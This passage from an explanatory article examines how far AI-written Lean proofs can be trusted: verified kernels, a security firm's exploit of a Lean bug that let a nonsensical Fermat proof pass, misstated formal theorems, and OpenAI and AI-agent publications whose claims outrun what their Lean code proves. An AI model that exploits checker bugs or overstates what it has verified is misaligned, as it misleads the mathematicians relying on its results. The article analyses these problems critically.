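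His next kernel, con-leche, doesn't have to justify every step each time it runs, because it comes with one proof about the whole program. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. False corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of False would have to correspond to a member of a set that has none. Con-leche can therefore never accept such a proof.

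This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche also uses about half as much computing time as the official kernel to check Mathlib in the Arena.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

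Another is that the proof about con-leche is valid. De Moura says that the official kernel checked it, although con-leche exists partly to guard against bugs in that kernel. The known bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so a proof would be unlikely to trigger one by accident. The Arena also has a 669 MB test named after con-leche, presumably its own code and proof, and nanoda accepts that test. For con-leche's theorem to be false, an error would probably have to get past two kernels. The Collatz case suggests this could happen, particularly since an AI wrote the proof, but Breitner supervised the work closely and nobody has reported any sign of it. People also have to confirm that con-leche's theorem expresses what they want from a kernel. De Moura hopes that simpler kernels, which Arthur Adjedj is developing, will make this easier.

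The remaining assumption is that the underlying software works correctly. Con-leche is a Lean program, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make it behave differently from the algorithm in the proof. The overflowing counter was one such runtime bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes another. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company's researchers found a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text. They exploited the fault to get Lean's blue ticks on a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof about the kernel's algorithm wouldn't have prevented this because, as the researchers stressed, the kernel's logic was not at fault.

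To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that Lean's and Rust's compilers or runtimes are very unlikely to share a bug. The attacker could again look for two different bugs, as in July, but this time both would have to be in the compilers or runtimes, because the proofs cover the checking algorithm. Con-ron relies on the theorem about con-leche, so it doesn't help if that theorem is wrong.

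In October, Lean 4.35.0 made these kernels easy to use through the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer. In the Arena's results from late November, none of the five kernels accepted any of the 97 invalid test proofs, although con-leche and con-ron declined to judge three of them. The tests include known exploits that the developers have since fixed, so the result is less impressive than the same score on new attacks would be.

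Lean4lean may soon be the third verified kernel. In October de Moura expected its proof within a few months, and by December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, though nobody had published it. De Moura particularly wants this proof because lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely that proving it correct would be a good way to find mistakes in the official kernel. The same closeness made lean4lean a poor independent check in July.

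### The Riemann hypothesis

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Breitner, people rushed to check the proof with con-leche.

Less than four months earlier, Kumar had also published an AI-assisted Lean file about a famous conjecture, and the two main kernels had accepted it because of bugs in their code. Con-leche's consistency proof made it far less plausible that the Riemann proof had been accepted because of a kernel bug. A sceptic who still suspected that the proof was false would have to look for a fault in con-leche's own theorem, a fault in the software con-leche runs on, or a contradiction in set theory.

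## What a checked proof leaves to human judgement (autumn 2026)

Con-leche could establish that Alpöge's file proved a certain formal statement, but people still had to decide whether that statement was the Riemann hypothesis. This wasn't hard, since Mathlib already has a short definition of the hypothesis to compare it with. It was much harder for some of the other theorems that AI systems proved in autumn 2026, and even a verified kernel couldn't help people decide whether a formal statement matched the intended theorem.

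### Two ways to misstate Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but a sound kernel won't accept any proof of it. Anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck and probably notice the mistake.

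It is more dangerous to make a statement too weak. Suppose somebody remembers that the numbers must be positive but types one sign the wrong way round:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hb : b > 0)
    (hc : c > 0) (hn : n ≥ 3) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so the assumption `ha` is never true and the theorem doesn't apply to any numbers. The last line proves the theorem from this contradiction, and every kernel will accept the proof. The faulty version of Erdős's Sidon-set conjecture, which allowed v to be 0, was provable for a similarly irrelevant reason.

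Lean's conventions can hide such mistakes. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) define n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so in Lean n is 0 and the number r = 1/(n + 1) is 1. Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although r was never properly defined. That identity is harmless because it holds for every number, but the same default value could make a more important claim provable. A careful translator would first require a proof that the set isn't empty.

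### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about a Lean project, particularly if AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Software can answer most of these questions. Comparator answers the third, and rechecking the proof with other kernels answers the fourth. But someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the statements.

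De Moura's main example is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without a formalisation might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. This is consistent with formalisation catching mistakes, but the three papers apparently share one mistake, so they are little more evidence than a single case.

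Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't contain a statement of the paper's main theorem. In paper 194, for example, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but a reader who sees Lean code beside the paper could easily think that a kernel had checked the whole conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected the same gap in OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis.

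Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. He suspects the company published before some formalisations were complete. He has no reason to think the remaining statements are wrong, but nobody had checked them systematically.

The published counts don't quite match, since 45 per cent of 722 is about 325, not 290. Buzzard may be counting papers for one figure and theorems for the other. According to Chen, the 722 papers cover 372 groups of results, so two papers can share a theorem. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. This is well below the 252 left after subtracting Buzzard's 38 from his 290. The paper may have used a stricter standard, or OpenAI may have added code later. None of these figures shows how many formal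 statements a person has compared with the papers.

The operators of Artificial Wasteland, a small website written by AI agents, applied Buzzard's questions to their own 26 Lean files. In *The Footprint Moved*, they report that six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The kernels could not have found these mistakes because they were in the English text. AI agents also compared the pages with the files, so they may have missed some cases.

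### When the definitions are longer than the kernel

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a long proof, the classification of finite simple groups takes a long time even to state. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. By 1 November the company Axiom had formalised the proof of the classification, which Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, calls the longest proof in the history of mathematics.

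A reader needs the Lean definitions of all those groups to know what Axiom proved. Most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib, so the statement relies on Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

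This one statement takes more reading than nanoda's entire code, which weakens one of de Moura's main reasons for trusting a kernel, that it is small enough for a person to inspect. People also have to inspect a kernel only once, whereas each new theorem may bring its own definitions to inspect.

Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If an AI system had defined one sporadic group incorrectly, the correct group would probably be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and nobody could prove it. The proof is good evidence against omissions, but it doesn't rule out errors that make the theorem easier to prove. If the definition of one family were so broad that it covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial. The length of Axiom's proof makes such a gross error unlikely, but an incorrect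 extra entry on the list might not break the proof and could go unnoticed.

An open conjecture doesn't have even this indirect support. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and there is no proof to suggest that those lines are right.

Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks into Lean suggests that the worry is justified. In spring 2026 the company announced 45,000 verified declarations, and Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation. Bastounis and colleagues quote less favourable reports from the Lean community. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what was already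 in Mathlib. McCarthy and Nugent looked at individual books, not all 26, but Lean had accepted the code they criticised. Meta had also checked whether the translations were faithful, mainly with other AI systems.

### Does the Lean proof match the written one?

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. One is to find a Lean proof of a formal statement that people already trust, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments. They argue that finding a Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

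They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. This established the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

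Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a smooth flow under an external force can break down in finite time, and published a Lean proof with the paper. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation that involves a smooth function F. It states that bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of the solution. The corresponding Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

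The difference comes from how the two proofs show that a sum of waves converges. Both write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k on a two-dimensional grid. Ignoring constants, bounds on m + 4 derivatives make the wave at frequency k no larger than |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3. The sum of |k|^−3 over the grid converges, but the Lean proof uses a general result that requires |k|^−4, so it needs a bound on one more derivative.

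This makes no difference to the main theorem. F is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as needed, and the Lean proof succeeds without the stronger bound. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different route, partly because it avoids an outside theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim the written proof is wrong.

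Their objection therefore doesn't affect de Moura's claim about the theorem, provided the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound in another paper can't rely on the kernel to have checked it. The same is true of every intermediate result that is in the paper but not in the Lean code.

They also argue that no AI system can guarantee faithful translation in general. Their argument replaces x + y = n in the "smallest n" example with an arbitrary polynomial equation. To know whether the definition makes sense, a translator has to know whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions, implies that no program can settle this for every polynomial, even if it could tell whether any other program eventually stops.

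This result concerns a translator that must never be wrong on any possible text, so it doesn't show how often AI systems mistranslate the texts people actually write. A translator also doesn't have to decide whether n exists, because it can leave that as an explicit gap for somebody to prove. AI may also help find mistakes. ChatGPT identified each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes after Bastounis and colleagues pointed it to the right passage.

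### De Moura's answers

De Moura accepts that checking the statement is a separate job from checking the proof. In his interview with The Peterman Pod, he imagined exporting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked how anyone would know that the file wasn't about 2 + 3 = 4. He answered that some independent kernels print the statements they have checked and everything those statements depend on. That works well for Fermat, but for the classification it would give the reader thousands of lines of definitions.

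He discussed the problem again with Lorica in October, under the headings of requirement gaps, model gaps and proof mismatches. In software verification, a requirement gap usually means that a specification omits something people need. A model gap means that the formal description differs from what it describes. For example, one way to verify a C program in Lean is to first describe the C language in Lean. If that description is wrong, the proof is about a language other than C. Similarly, a mathematical proof that used a wrong definition of a sporadic group would be about a different object.

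De Moura expects people to remain responsible for specifications. He told The Peterman Pod that they will always be "in the loop", telling AI what they want, and that they have to understand the abstractions in its libraries. The classification doesn't match this description, because AI generated the library and apparently nobody had carefully read its definitions of the sporadic groups.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics but fear that a rushed effort would probably do "lasting damage". If a library contains a wrong definition, theorems that use it can still have valid proofs, but they will be about something other than what their names suggest.

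### Who can run the check?

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days and which ran to 13 million lines. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and he compiled the proof on that. Most mathematicians don't have such a machine, so in practice they have to trust someone who does.

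Rechecking the largest projects with independent kernels is also a problem. De Moura admitted in October that Lean's current approach "does not scale" to them. The table roughly estimates the resources rechecking them would take if export size and checking time grew in proportion to lines of code. The estimates start from Mathlib's 5.9 GB export and the roughly 100 seconds con-leche takes to check the library with eight threads.

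| Project | Lines of Lean | Estimated export | Estimated checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 5.9 GB | under 2 minutes |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | 13 million | 31 GB | 9 minutes |
| The general Courtade–Kumar theorem | 50 million | 118 GB | 33 minutes |
| A proposed library | 1 billion | 2,400 GB | 11 hours |

On these estimates, the time is manageable and file size is the bigger obstacle. De Moura wants a more compact export format and kernels that recheck only what has changed. Until Lean has them, the hardest proofs to check with several kernels are huge AI-written ones, whose code people are also least likely to be able to read themselves.

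### Checking and understanding

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He won't say he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. A stranger can recheck a Lean proof, unlike an eminent mathematician's word, at least if the proof is small enough. But Friedman is right that the stranger wouldn't learn why the theorem is true by rechecking the proof.

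Many mathematicians care more about why a theorem is true than about whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medallists, in which solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They add that people want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely because its ideas might be useful elsewhere, and that nobody is likely to look for ideas in millions of lines of Lean.

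De Moura told The Peterman Pod that anyone who formalises something understands it much better afterwards. This is plausible when people do the work, but when an AI system formalises Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, nobody has to learn anything from it. He also expects that some people will always polish proofs to communicate ideas, just as some still make furniture by hand although machines can do it. The comparison suggests that explanation is an optional craft, whereas the medallists regard understanding as the purpose of mathematics.

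De Moura is more convincing when he says that people can make progress without understanding everything, as Commelin's team did in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. But Scholze could explain that proof, and there may be no person who can explain a proof that an AI system both finds and formalises.
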